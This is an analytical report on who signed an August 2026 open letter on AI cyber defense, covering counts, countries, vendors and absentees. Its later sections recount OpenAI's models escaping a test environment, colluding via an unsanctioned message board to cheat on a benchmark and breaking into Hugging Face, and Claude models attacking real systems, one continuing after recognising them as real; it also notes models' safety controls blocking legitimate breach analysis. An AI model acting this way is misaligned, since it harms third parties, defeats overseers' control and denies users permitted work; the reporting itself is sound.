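# Who signed the August 2026 open letter on AI cyber defense, and who did not

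## What the letter says and how organizations joined it

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on its website on 27 August 2026. More than 100 organizations supported it at publication, and no individuals signed. The signatories warn that attackers will soon use artificial intelligence (AI) far more widely to break into computer systems, and they call on companies and governments to strengthen their defenses before that happens.

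The best-known signatories are other large AI and cloud computing companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Irish Times, called Anthropic OpenAI's "archrival" and also highlighted the security company CrowdStrike and the card networks Visa and Mastercard. Three days after the letter was published, *'A wave of AI attacks on critical infrastructure is coming'*, on the Israeli news site Ynetnews, described two other AI developers, Facebook's owner Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, as "notably absent", but gave no reason for either absence.

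How much a name's presence or absence means depends on what the signatories endorsed and how OpenAI compiled the list.

### The warning and the three principles

The signatories write that defenders have "a limited window", because AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. They say hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet are at risk. These are all critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, which also include electricity, banking and communications. The signatories argue that AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find and repair weaknesses that have built up over years. OpenAI calls this period the defenders' window. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the advantage this period gives defenders as "meaningful but potentially temporary".

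Three principles follow from the warning:

- Security as organizations now practice it will not be enough. Old bugs, unpatched software, weak login checks and overly generous permissions have left systems exposed, and security teams, above all in critical infrastructure, have long had too little money and too few people.
- More defenders should have AI that is good at security work. Such AI can give a small team specialist skills it could not otherwise afford, and a fix that one organization has tested can protect many others.
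- The response has to be collective and international. The signatories add that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", on the ground that no single company should control the future.

The letter contains no data or forecast to support the phrase "in the coming months". *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), from the technology news site SiliconANGLE, cites an 18 August advisory in which three US agencies reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts for reconnaissance against a line of Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery in places such as waterworks. It also cites CrowdStrike's finding that in the first half of 2026 attackers had started using 88% of newly published sample exploits within 48 hours. Both support the claim that the danger is growing, but neither shows how many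 months defenders have. CrowdStrike also signed the letter and sells protection against attacks.

John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures industrial and internet-connected devices, accepted the letter's technical premise but doubted its optimism. He told SiliconANGLE that in industrial systems "the current pace of remediation is glacial". Operators must negotiate a time to shut equipment down, and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. The signatories partly anticipate this problem. Where an operator cannot patch a system without disrupting an essential service, they recommend "compensating controls", which are other protections placed around the unpatched system. The advice is sensible, but it implies that AI's speed at finding flaws will help least in some of the places that most worry the signatories.

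### What the signatories ask of four audiences

The requests to "every organization" are the most general, and they apply to the signatories too. The letter asks leaders to make cyber defense an immediate priority, with the urgency of an incident that outranks everything except critical business operations. It asks them to fix the most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes worked. It also asks them to demand better security in whatever they buy or build, including code written by AI, and to limit each user and program to the access it needs. The letter suggests using cheaper AI models for broad coverage and saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems.

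The signatories want cybersecurity companies and their technology partners to keep testing defenses against the strongest available AI, make AI-powered tools usable by the operators of critical infrastructure, and give those operators hands-on help. They also want the companies and their partners to share threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and tested instructions for responding to an attack.

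The signatories make more requests of governments than of the frontier AI companies. They want governments to coordinate defense at local, national and international levels, pay for it where essential services lack staff or budget, "impose costs on attackers", and speed up the expansion of trusted access programs. In these programs, an AI company gives vetted defenders models or features that it withholds from the public, because a model that can find a flaw for a system's owner can also find it for an intruder. OpenAI began its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot, and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the program's rule that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI's later program, Daybreak, has a Blue tier that offers its mainline models for common defensive work and a Red tier that gives approved organizations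 specialized cyber models. Anthropic started a comparable program, Project Glasswing, in April 2026.

The security blog flyingpenguin objected that the signatories were asking governments to hurry along a product that OpenAI sells. The conflict of interest is real but hard to avoid, since only the developer of a restricted model can grant access to it. The blog argues that defenders need not depend on restricted access. They could run their own gateway, which would keep credentials and logs in their hands and let them choose between outside models and one on a local machine.

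The remaining audience is the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. The letter does not define the term or list the companies it covers. The signatories ask these companies for "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support, especially for critical infrastructure defenders with few resources. They also ask the companies to build tools for monitoring AI systems and to make sure that every AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) has an identity that someone can trace and hold to account.

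Press accounts of this last set of requests do not quite match the published text. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reported a request that developers give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents. Ynetnews described something similar, and SiliconANGLE mentioned support during live incidents and called the list for AI developers the longest of the four. In the copy of the page stored on 27 August, that list is the shortest, at about 65 words, and does not mention access during an attack. The reporters may have worked from an earlier draft. If so, some organizations may also have agreed to a slightly different text from the one now published above their names.

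### What a signature committed an organization to

Signing the letter did not commit an organization to anything specific. Axios noted on the day of publication that the signatories had made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments. TechInformed, a business technology site, added that the letter does not say which signatories would supply the money and practical help, or when. The closest the letter comes to a target is advising security companies to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but it gives no figures or dates. The word "pledge" in the trade publication SecurityWeek's headline, *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*, is too strong. The signatories recommend actions, many of them to other people, and a company could sign without changing its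 budget.

Several security specialists wanted companies to contribute more themselves. In CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that earn billions from security customers did not offer free threat intelligence, or free services to towns that cannot pay. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the letter. He expected companies that believed in the emergency to put substantial resources of their own at risk.

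A week later, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), dated 3 September, OpenAI separately committed $1 billion in subsidized access to Daybreak, training, technical support and partnerships. It said it aimed to see the support used within six months. Much of the support is access to OpenAI's own product, and the commitment places no obligation on any other signatory.

The letter also contains no request for laws that would bind the companies that signed it. OpenAI went further in its October paper, proposing that governments require AI developers, and the businesses that run or deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. Signing the letter in August did not mean endorsing that proposal.

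Signing required so little that the list is weak evidence of how much any organization intends to do. It is better evidence that the organizations were willing to be publicly associated with OpenAI and this warning. Even that association had commercial uses for some. TechInformed observed that the password manager company 1Password had tied the appeal to integrations it already offers.

### How names got onto the list

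The page already listed the original signatories when OpenAI published it, so the company must have collected their names beforehand. The page does not identify the organizations OpenAI approached. The organizers told SiliconANGLE that more names would follow.

The copy of the page stored on 27 August has no notice about joining. By 29 August OpenAI had added an invitation to join, with a note that every submission was "subject to approval" and that the page would show only the names of approved organizations, not their logos. OpenAI decided which requests to accept, but did not publish its grounds for approval or the names of any applicants it rejected on the page. It controlled the list throughout, and the list kept growing, which is one reason press reports give different totals.

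OpenAI could also remove names. National Australia Bank was the only Australian organization on the list when the trade publication IDM first reported on the letter, in *NAB Joins Global Cyber Defence Call*. The bank's name was gone two days after it appeared. IDM's follow-up, *NAB (Un)joins Global Cyber Defence Call*, reported that the list had meanwhile grown from 127 names to 156 and that no other organization had dropped off. IDM asked both the bank and OpenAI whether the bank had signed, whether it had authorized the listing and who had requested the removal. Neither answered by the deadline. The bank may have changed its mind, an employee without the authority to sign may have submitted its name, or OpenAI may have made a mistake. IDM noticed the new wording about approval at the same time, but reported nothing that connects it with the bank.

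The episode is also a reason to be careful about the names that are present. For many of them, the public evidence of support is OpenAI's own page. Others have confirmed their support themselves, including the British security company Sophos, which said that it signed and explained why in a post by John Peterson, also titled *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

### Why an organization can be missing

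A missing name can have any of these explanations:

- OpenAI never asked the organization, and the organization did not apply on its own.
- The organization considered the letter and declined. It might have disagreed with the text, or its lawyers might have been slow, or it might simply have preferred not to appear on a competitor's website.
- It applied, and OpenAI had not yet replied or had refused.
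- It joined after the date of the copy that someone is reading.
- Its parent company or a subsidiary signed. Google is on the list, for instance, and the security company Wiz, which Google owns, is not. It can also work the other way round: flyingpenguin points out that the investment firm Thoma Bravo did not sign, though three security companies it owns did.
- OpenAI removed the name, as it did with National Australia Bank.

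Outsiders can't tell whether an organization missing from the list was never asked to sign or was asked and declined, but critics and reporters have sometimes assumed one or the other. On the day the letter came out, flyingpenguin correctly noted that either could be true of the missing hospitals and water utilities. Later, though, the same post says that Merck, FedEx and Maersk, three companies that suffered heavy losses from the NotPetya malware, "said no to this letter", and it uses the word "declined" for a string of technology companies and banks. It quotes no statement from any of them and offers no evidence that OpenAI had invited them.

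An organization's absence from the list is not evidence that it refused to sign unless the organization, OpenAI or someone with direct knowledge says it refused. Ynetnews accurately described Meta and xAI as "notably absent", but their absence alone does not show what either company thought of the letter.

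## How many organizations signed, and from which countries

The first exact count of signatories was 116, and by early September the list had reached 156. Most of the totals reported in between were probably correct when someone checked OpenAI's page. About four in five of the signatories with a known home country are American.

### Why the totals differ

The most common figure in the press is "more than 100". On the day of publication, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and "more than 100 other companies" were behind the letter. The Irish Times' reprint of the New York Times report, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) used much the same wording a day later. So did CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for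 Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* on 29 August, when the list was well past 120. The figure fits every known version of the list, so it is little help in working out how long the list was on a given day.

International Business Times' *Big Tech Is Again Sounding the Alarm on AI* (2026) and a short OODA Loop news brief, *‘We have a limited window’*, both give the figure of 116. These counts are probably not independent, because both name OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices in that order, and OODA Loop was summarizing another outlet's report. But flyingpenguin also worked from 116 names and published most of them, so a list of that length did exist.

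Other outlets reported higher totals within a day or so. TechRadar reported over 120 in *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*, and the Dutch telecoms news service Telecompaper reported more than 130 in *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. The 27 August copy of OpenAI's page has 128 names.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Total |
|---|---|---|
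| 27 August | Axios | Four named companies and more than 100 others |
| 27 August | OpenAI's page (stored copy) | 128 |
| 28 August | The Irish Times | OpenAI and more than 100 others |
| 28 August | Insurance Journal | OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others |
| 28 August | International Business Times | 116 |
| 28 August | TechRadar | Over 120 |
| About 28 August | IDM, first report | 127 |
| By 28 August | SecurityWeek | Nearly 130 |
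| By 28 August | Telecompaper | OpenAI and more than 130 others |
| By 29 August | OODA Loop | 116 |
| 29 August | CircleID | More than 100 |
| By 2 September | TechInformed | OpenAI and more than 150 others |
| 3 September | OpenAI | More than 150 |
| By 4 September | IDM, follow-up | 156 |

The counts differ mostly because OpenAI was adding names while reporters were writing. A later report can still give an older count, because a reporter can publish a figure hours after collecting it. Telecompaper's item, which reported "more than 130", carries the time 08:47. If that is Dutch time on 28 August, it appeared about seven hours before International Business Times reported 116. The lower number may have come from a list that OpenAI gave reporters in advance. This is a guess, but it fits the signs that some reporters had an earlier draft of the letter.

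Telecompaper's figure is the hardest to explain, since IDM counted 127 names at about the same time. Telecompaper may have rounded generously. Wording accounts for some of the smaller differences. OpenAI is on its own list, so a reporter who counts "OpenAI and X others" should give a number one lower than a reporter who counts every name.

Two later statements probably overstate how many organizations had signed at publication. IDM's follow-up gives 127 signatories on 27 August, but its first report said that counts at release ranged from 100 to 116 and that the list had grown since. OpenAI wrote on 3 September that it had made its call the week before "alongside more than 150 organizations". No count from 27 or 28 August is that high, so some of those organizations must have signed after the letter was published.

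Going from 127 to 156, the latest exact total, took at least 30 additions, because OpenAI also removed National Australia Bank.

### The bank that vanished and the companies that appeared

IDM's list of 127 names and the stored copy's list of 128 differ by more than one signature. National Australia Bank is on IDM's list but not in the stored copy. If both counts are exact, the stored copy must include at least two organizations that IDM did not count.

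The dates don't fit together well either. flyingpenguin found the bank among the 116, and IDM reported that it disappeared two days after it was first listed. If the bank was on the page at publication, it should have stayed until about 29 August, and a copy from 27 August should include it. Perhaps the copy is dated to the day an archive first recorded the page, and its text is somewhat newer. The text can't be much newer, because it lacks the invitation to join that was on the page by 29 August. OpenAI may also have removed the bank sooner than IDM realized, or the name may have been lost when software extracted the page's text. The early versions displayed logos, which are easier to lose in a text copy than plain names.

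Whichever explanation is right, the bank's absence from the 128-name copy does not mean that it was never on the list.

Nokia, the Finnish maker of telecoms equipment, is not on the 128-name list, and flyingpenguin had placed it among the telecom companies that did not sign. But on 29 August CircleID named it among the letter's backers and noted that the list had stayed open after publication. Nokia most likely joined in the two days after publication, when OpenAI was inviting applications subject to its approval. CircleID could have made a mistake, but there is no sign that it did.

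The evidence is better for the software company Atlassian, which was also on flyingpenguin's list of absentees. IDM compared versions of the page and reported that OpenAI added Atlassian after 28 August. NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, is a partial third example because flyingpenguin listed it as absent, but its technology services company, NTT DATA, is among the 128. Lists of non-signatories from the first day or two were therefore soon out of date.

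### Counting related companies once

Some signatories belong to the same corporate group. IBM owns the open-source software company Red Hat, and the insurance broker Marsh and the consultancy Oliver Wyman are part of one group. Counting each pair once reduces the total from 128 to 126.

A stricter rule would merge companies with a common owner even when that owner did not sign. Thoma Bravo's three companies, Darktrace, Sophos and Proofpoint, would count as one, which would leave 124. That seems too strict, since all three sell under their own names.

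Takeovers have also made the list shorter than it might have been. flyingpenguin notes that five AI security companies are represented only through the larger signatories that bought them. Protect AI, for example, now belongs to Palo Alto Networks, and Lakera to Check Point. By contrast, IBM and Red Hat are both listed, although IBM owns Red Hat. Even the strictest merging of related signatories changes the total by only about 3%, far less than the list grew in its first week.

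### Where the signatories are based

flyingpenguin was able to identify 108 of its 116 names and assigned each to a country. It counted 87 as American, or 81%. The six from the European Union were two German companies and one each from the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Sweden.

The 128-name list includes at least three organizations missing from that tally: the Spanish bank BBVA, the Indian technology services company HCLTech, and NTT DATA. The right-hand column adds these three to the tally and removes National Australia Bank.

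| Home country or region | flyingpenguin's tally | With the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 87 |
| European Union | 6 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 6 |
| Israel | 4 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 |
| **Total identified** | **108** | **110** |

The American share falls only slightly, to 79%. That figure leaves out 18 of the 128 names, assuming that OpenAI removed nobody except the bank. If none of the 18 is American, the share is 68%, and if all of them are, it is 82%. American organizations are a large majority either way, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "80%" for the full list. That figure is even less reliable for the 156 names of early September, which include Nokia and other late signers.

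Assigning a company to a country also takes some judgment. flyingpenguin counts Accenture as American, though its parent company is legally Irish. It lists KPMG as American and PwC as British, though both are worldwide networks of national firms. Three of the six signatories counted as British have foreign owners. SoftBank, a Japanese group, owns Arm, and Thoma Bravo, an American firm, owns Darktrace and Sophos. Sorting by owner would cut the British total to three and raise the American one from 87 to 89, which would hardly change the overall picture.

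IDM made a similar choice about Atlassian, which was founded in Sydney but is now legally based in the United States. By IDM's count, no signatory was headquartered in Australia after National Australia Bank was removed.

### The call for a "global response"

The signatories write that "a global response is necessary" and that it will require new partnerships. The blog flyingpenguin found this funny given who had signed, and compared the letter to baseball's World Series. The comparison is a fair description of the list. The blog found no signatories from China (and so no Chinese AI developers), India, South Korea, Taiwan, Africa or Latin America, including Brazil. HCLTech, an Indian company, has since signed. IDM also found none from New Zealand.

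Headquarters are a poor measure of the signatories' reach, however. Microsoft, Visa and Cloudflare have customers in many countries where no organization signed, and when Microsoft repairs a flaw, it protects users there too. OpenAI is American and gathered the original names before publication, so the list probably reflects whom it already knew. A Brazilian bank or a Korean electronics company may not have heard about the letter in time. The tally is good evidence that the coalition was mostly American when it formed, but readers can infer very little from it about what organizations elsewhere thought of the proposal.

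flyingpenguin has a further complaint about Europe. It says that two EU laws, NIS2 for essential sectors and DORA for finance, already impose the incident reporting and repair duties that the letter requests. There is some overlap on repairs, but the signatories do not propose a legal duty to report incidents. The small European total could mean that companies already under such laws saw little use in a voluntary appeal, or that OpenAI asked few of them.

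On 22 June, two months before the letter, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. They asked leaders to strengthen basic security and reduce their exposure. Agencies in Australia and New Zealand had thus backed a similar message, although by IDM's count neither country has an organization on OpenAI's list. IDM noted that the letter went further than the agencies on one point, by asking that hospitals, water utilities and local governments be given capable defensive models.

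OpenAI's $1 billion in support also went first to the United States, where OpenAI grouped its work under the name Daybreak for America. OpenAI called the commitment global and said it intended to extend the program to partner countries "in the coming weeks", without naming any.

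## The AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers that signed

Of the 128 organizations on the stored list, 27 develop AI models, run cloud services, make chips or computers, or sell products built on AI. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into, also signed.

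| Main business | Signatories on the 128-name list |
|---|---|
| General AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft |
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Red Hat |
| Chips and computers | AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Cerebras, Micron, Dell |
| Hosting of AI models and datasets | Hugging Face |
| AI coding tools | Cognition, Replit, Lovable, Factory |
| AI for search, office work and law | Perplexity, EXA.ai, Glean, Harvey |
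| Training data and testing of models | Scale AI, Mercor, Arena, Fleet AI |

Some of these companies would fit in more than one row. Google and Microsoft, for instance, also run very large cloud services. Meta, which did not sign, holds a large stake in Scale AI.

Only the four companies in the first row are clearly frontier AI companies, and flyingpenguin names the same four. The signatories ask frontier AI companies for model access, funding and training, so nearly all of them are making requests of other companies.

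The big American cloud companies all signed, but the European providers OVH, Hetzner and Scaleway did not. The gaps are larger among chipmakers. Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, TSMC and Samsung are on neither flyingpenguin's list of 116 names nor the 128-name list.

Six of the 27 (Cerebras, Scale AI, Harvey, Glean, Arena and Fleet AI) are not among the 108 names that flyingpenguin identified. Some may have been among the eight it could not verify, but Cerebras and Scale AI are easy to identify, so they probably joined between the two versions of the list.

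### Rivals on a competitor's website

The heads of these companies had signed a letter together in June. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman supported rules that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026). They signed that letter as individuals, but the companies themselves signed the August letter, which one of them published on a page it controlled.

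The letter's phrase "the defenders' window" echoes *The Defender's Window*, an essay by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The essay argued that AI could change the economics of security in defenders' favor.

flyingpenguin calls the four model developers the letter's authors, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic, Google or Microsoft wrote any of it. Nor do those three companies or Amazon Web Services appear to have explained publicly why they signed.

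Their business interests make the signatures less surprising. Anthropic runs a trusted access program, Project Glasswing, so it stands to gain as much as OpenAI if governments help such programs expand. According to flyingpenguin, Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft were already partners in Glasswing, and Oracle took part in OpenAI's program. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Oracle, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras have agreed to supply OpenAI with chips or computing capacity. A supplier has an obvious reason to sign when a large customer asks it to, particularly if signing has no downside.

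The letter's statement that "no single company should control the future" may have reassured competitors. Google and Anthropic would have found it harder to endorse a text that presented OpenAI as the industry's leader.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure earlier that week. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the models and datasets on the public site. The company did not yet know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face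 systems, companies say*.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models got out of the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other online services. OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said all the evidence suggested that the models were narrowly pursuing a solution to the test.

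TechInformed reported that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions between 9 and 13 July. The true total may be higher, since this figure includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents, each in its own separate test environment, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the benchmark, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this cheating. These figures count running copies, not different models.

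METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation. It focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, the models' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It is good independent evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but not of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

The independent assessment and OpenAI's full technical report came out on 26 August, the day before the letter. The technical report was more embarrassing than the July announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened. In July, OpenAI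 had written that its security team discovered the activity internally, but had not said when.

Many of the original signatories therefore probably agreed to sign before they could read the full report, though they could have known the outline of the incident for more than a month.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found that in six of them the models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

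Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The three incidents involved different models, which behaved differently when they met real systems:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and it continued the attack.
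- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software online, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further in. Its reasoning had raised the possibility that this was a real attack, and then dismissed it.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped without prompting after concluding that the system was real.

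Crellin (2026) wrote in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, that Claude "broke out of its testing environment". That description fits OpenAI's incident better, because OpenAI's models found and exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open by mistake.

Anthropic drew the same contrast and argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. This argument is only partly convincing, because the open connection explains how the models reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had identified one as real. Anthropic disclosed those runs and acknowledged that Mythos 5 had also fallen short. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had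 stopped, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The incidents support the letter's complaint about basic security. The models got in without sophisticated methods, through flaws such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has not named any of the three affected organizations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they signed the letter.

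### Why the missing incidents matter

The letter does not mention any of these breaches, though they were already public. The press made the connection immediately. Crellin's report opened with the breaches, and Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* joked that, as in a horror film, the call was coming from inside the house.

The letter was weaker because its signatories gave no evidence for their forecast, though two of them had just published some of the best available. Brockman did discuss the breach in his essay, where he wrote that he had afterwards asked ChatGPT to check his personal website. ChatGPT found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Nobody involved has said why the letter leaves out the breach.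 OpenAI may have omitted it because a neutral text was easier for competitors and banks to sign, and may also have preferred not to remind people of it.

The omission also affects the letter's recommendations. The letter treats the danger as coming from attackers outside the companies that signed, and it asks governments to "impose costs on attackers". The signatories do not address cases like the July breach, in which a frontier AI company was running a test and its own models attacked someone else's systems without any person directing them. The Record noted that the breach raised questions about liability, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

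The signatories ask frontier AI companies for traceable identities for AI agents and better continuous monitoring, which might have helped OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner. But they do not ask developers to contain models more securely during tests, which is the most direct lesson of the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories could easily have asked developers to strengthen containment, as OpenAI said in July it was doing, or to review their own tests, as Anthropic had done and had urged others to do.

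The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic are not an admission of fault, then. Both companies had announced changes to their testing separately.

Hugging Face's signature is easier to understand. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI had brought the company into its trusted access program, and the two were investigating the breach together. In a comment OpenAI published, Delangue had also said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for "broad access to AI for every defender". The letter makes a similar case. Hugging Face could support it without being satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards, so its signature is little evidence for or against them.

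### Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers

Hugging Face wanted wider access partly because of what happened when it investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's models. It first tried to analyze the intrusion with commercial AI models, but their safety controls treated the attack data as potentially harmful and blocked the work, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. Fortune (2026) later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, did not sign the letter.

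No known Chinese developer is on the 128-name list. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all missing, although the signatories base their warning on the growing abilities of models "around the world". These absences also matter in practice, because a developer cannot vet users through a trusted access program when anyone can download its model. The signatories call for "responsible model access" but do not say what that would mean for an open-weight model.

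Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, two well-known developers outside China, are also missing. Neither was among flyingpenguin's 116 names or on the 128-name list, though either could have joined later. Both had shown interest in the subject by late July, when they were partners in a group of companies promoting open tools for cyber defense. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* introduced the group. The alliance wants defenders to be able to run and adapt capable models themselves, and cites Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 as proof that they need this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on its list of partners.

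Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Hugging Face joined the alliance and are also represented among the letter's signatories, so supporting one did not rule out supporting the other. The alliance says that defenders need both open and closed models. Mistral and Cohere may be absent from the letter because OpenAI never asked them to sign, rather than because the letter favors restricted access.

The same may be true of the Chinese developers. One of them, Z.ai, is missing from the alliance's list of partners as well as from OpenAI's letter, even though the alliance uses Z.ai's model as an example.

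## The security vendors and consultancies that signed

At least 50 of the 128 organizations on the stored list (39%) sell cybersecurity or advise other companies on technology. That is nearly twice the number of AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers. Most of the 50 would earn more if readers followed the letter's advice, so several critics have treated the letter as advertising. The same companies also investigate break-ins and know a great deal about how attackers work.

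A company counts as a security vendor if its main business is selling security products or services. Consultancies and IT service companies have their own row because security is only part of what they sell.

| Type | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Established security vendors | 1Password, Akamai, Cato Networks, Check Point, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, F5, Fortinet, Okta, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint, SentinelOne, Snyk, Sophos, Tenable, TrendAI, Zscaler | 18 |
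| Younger vendors, many selling AI-run testing and defense | Abnormal AI, Aikido, APIsec, Cogent Security, Corridor, Cotool, Cyera, depthfirst, Dropzone.ai, Obsidian Security, Octane Security, Outtake AI, Prophet Security, RunSybil, Socket, Tenzai, XBOW | 17 |
| Research, testing and bug bounty firms | Calif, Cantina Security, HackerOne, SpecterOps, Trail of Bits | 5 |
| Consultancies and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, HCLTech, KPMG, NTT DATA, Oliver Wyman, PwC, Unisys, WWT | 10 |

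Fifty is a minimum, because 12 of the 128 signatories remain unsorted. The count relies on the names flyingpenguin identified and on later additions such as HCLTech. If all 12 were security vendors or consultancies, the share would be 48%.

Some of the choices are debatable. The table includes Cloudflare, Akamai and F5, which deliver web traffic as well as protecting it. Without them the total would be 47. The table excludes Cisco because it mainly sells networking equipment. It also excludes the search software company Elastic, the privacy app Cloaked, and Cape, a mobile carrier that markets itself on privacy. Including all four would raise the total to 54.

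The least familiar signers are the younger companies. XBOW, RunSybil and Tenzai sell AI that attacks a customer's systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. depthfirst uses AI to look for flaws in code, and Prophet Security and Dropzone.ai use it to investigate security alerts. Tenzai raised $75 million in its first funding round, in November 2025, according to flyingpenguin.

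The five research firms do related work that relies more on people. HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outside hackers to report flaws, and Trail of Bits audits software. The consultancies mostly help large organizations choose, install and run products that other companies make.

### The vendors that did not sign

flyingpenguin claims that the companies selling security signed "unanimously". Its own table of absentees, based on the 116-name version of the list, shows otherwise. Rapid7 and Qualys, which compete with Tenable in finding unpatched systems, were missing. So were Netskope, Arctic Wolf, Huntress and Tanium. HackerOne's rivals Bugcrowd and Synack had not signed, and neither had Horizon3 and Pentera, which sell automated attack testing much as XBOW does. Among the consultancies, KPMG and PwC signed without the other two of the "Big Four" accounting networks,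 Deloitte and EY. Some of these companies may have joined later, as Nokia and Atlassian did.

Security vendors and consultancies would all benefit from higher security spending, so a commercial motive alone doesn't explain which ones signed. OpenAI's choice of whom to approach may have mattered more. It had already given some of the signers, including SpecterOps and Zscaler, access to its restricted models.

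The most important gap is in industrial security. Dragos, Claroty, Nozomi, Armis and Forescout specialize in protecting the control systems of factories, power grids and waterworks, or the devices connected to them, but flyingpenguin found none of these companies among the signatories. Siemens, Schneider, Rockwell and Honeywell, which make such control systems, were missing too. Yet OpenAI and the other signatories tell security companies to work with the manufacturers that supply critical infrastructure, so that operators get patches, or guidance until a patch is ready.

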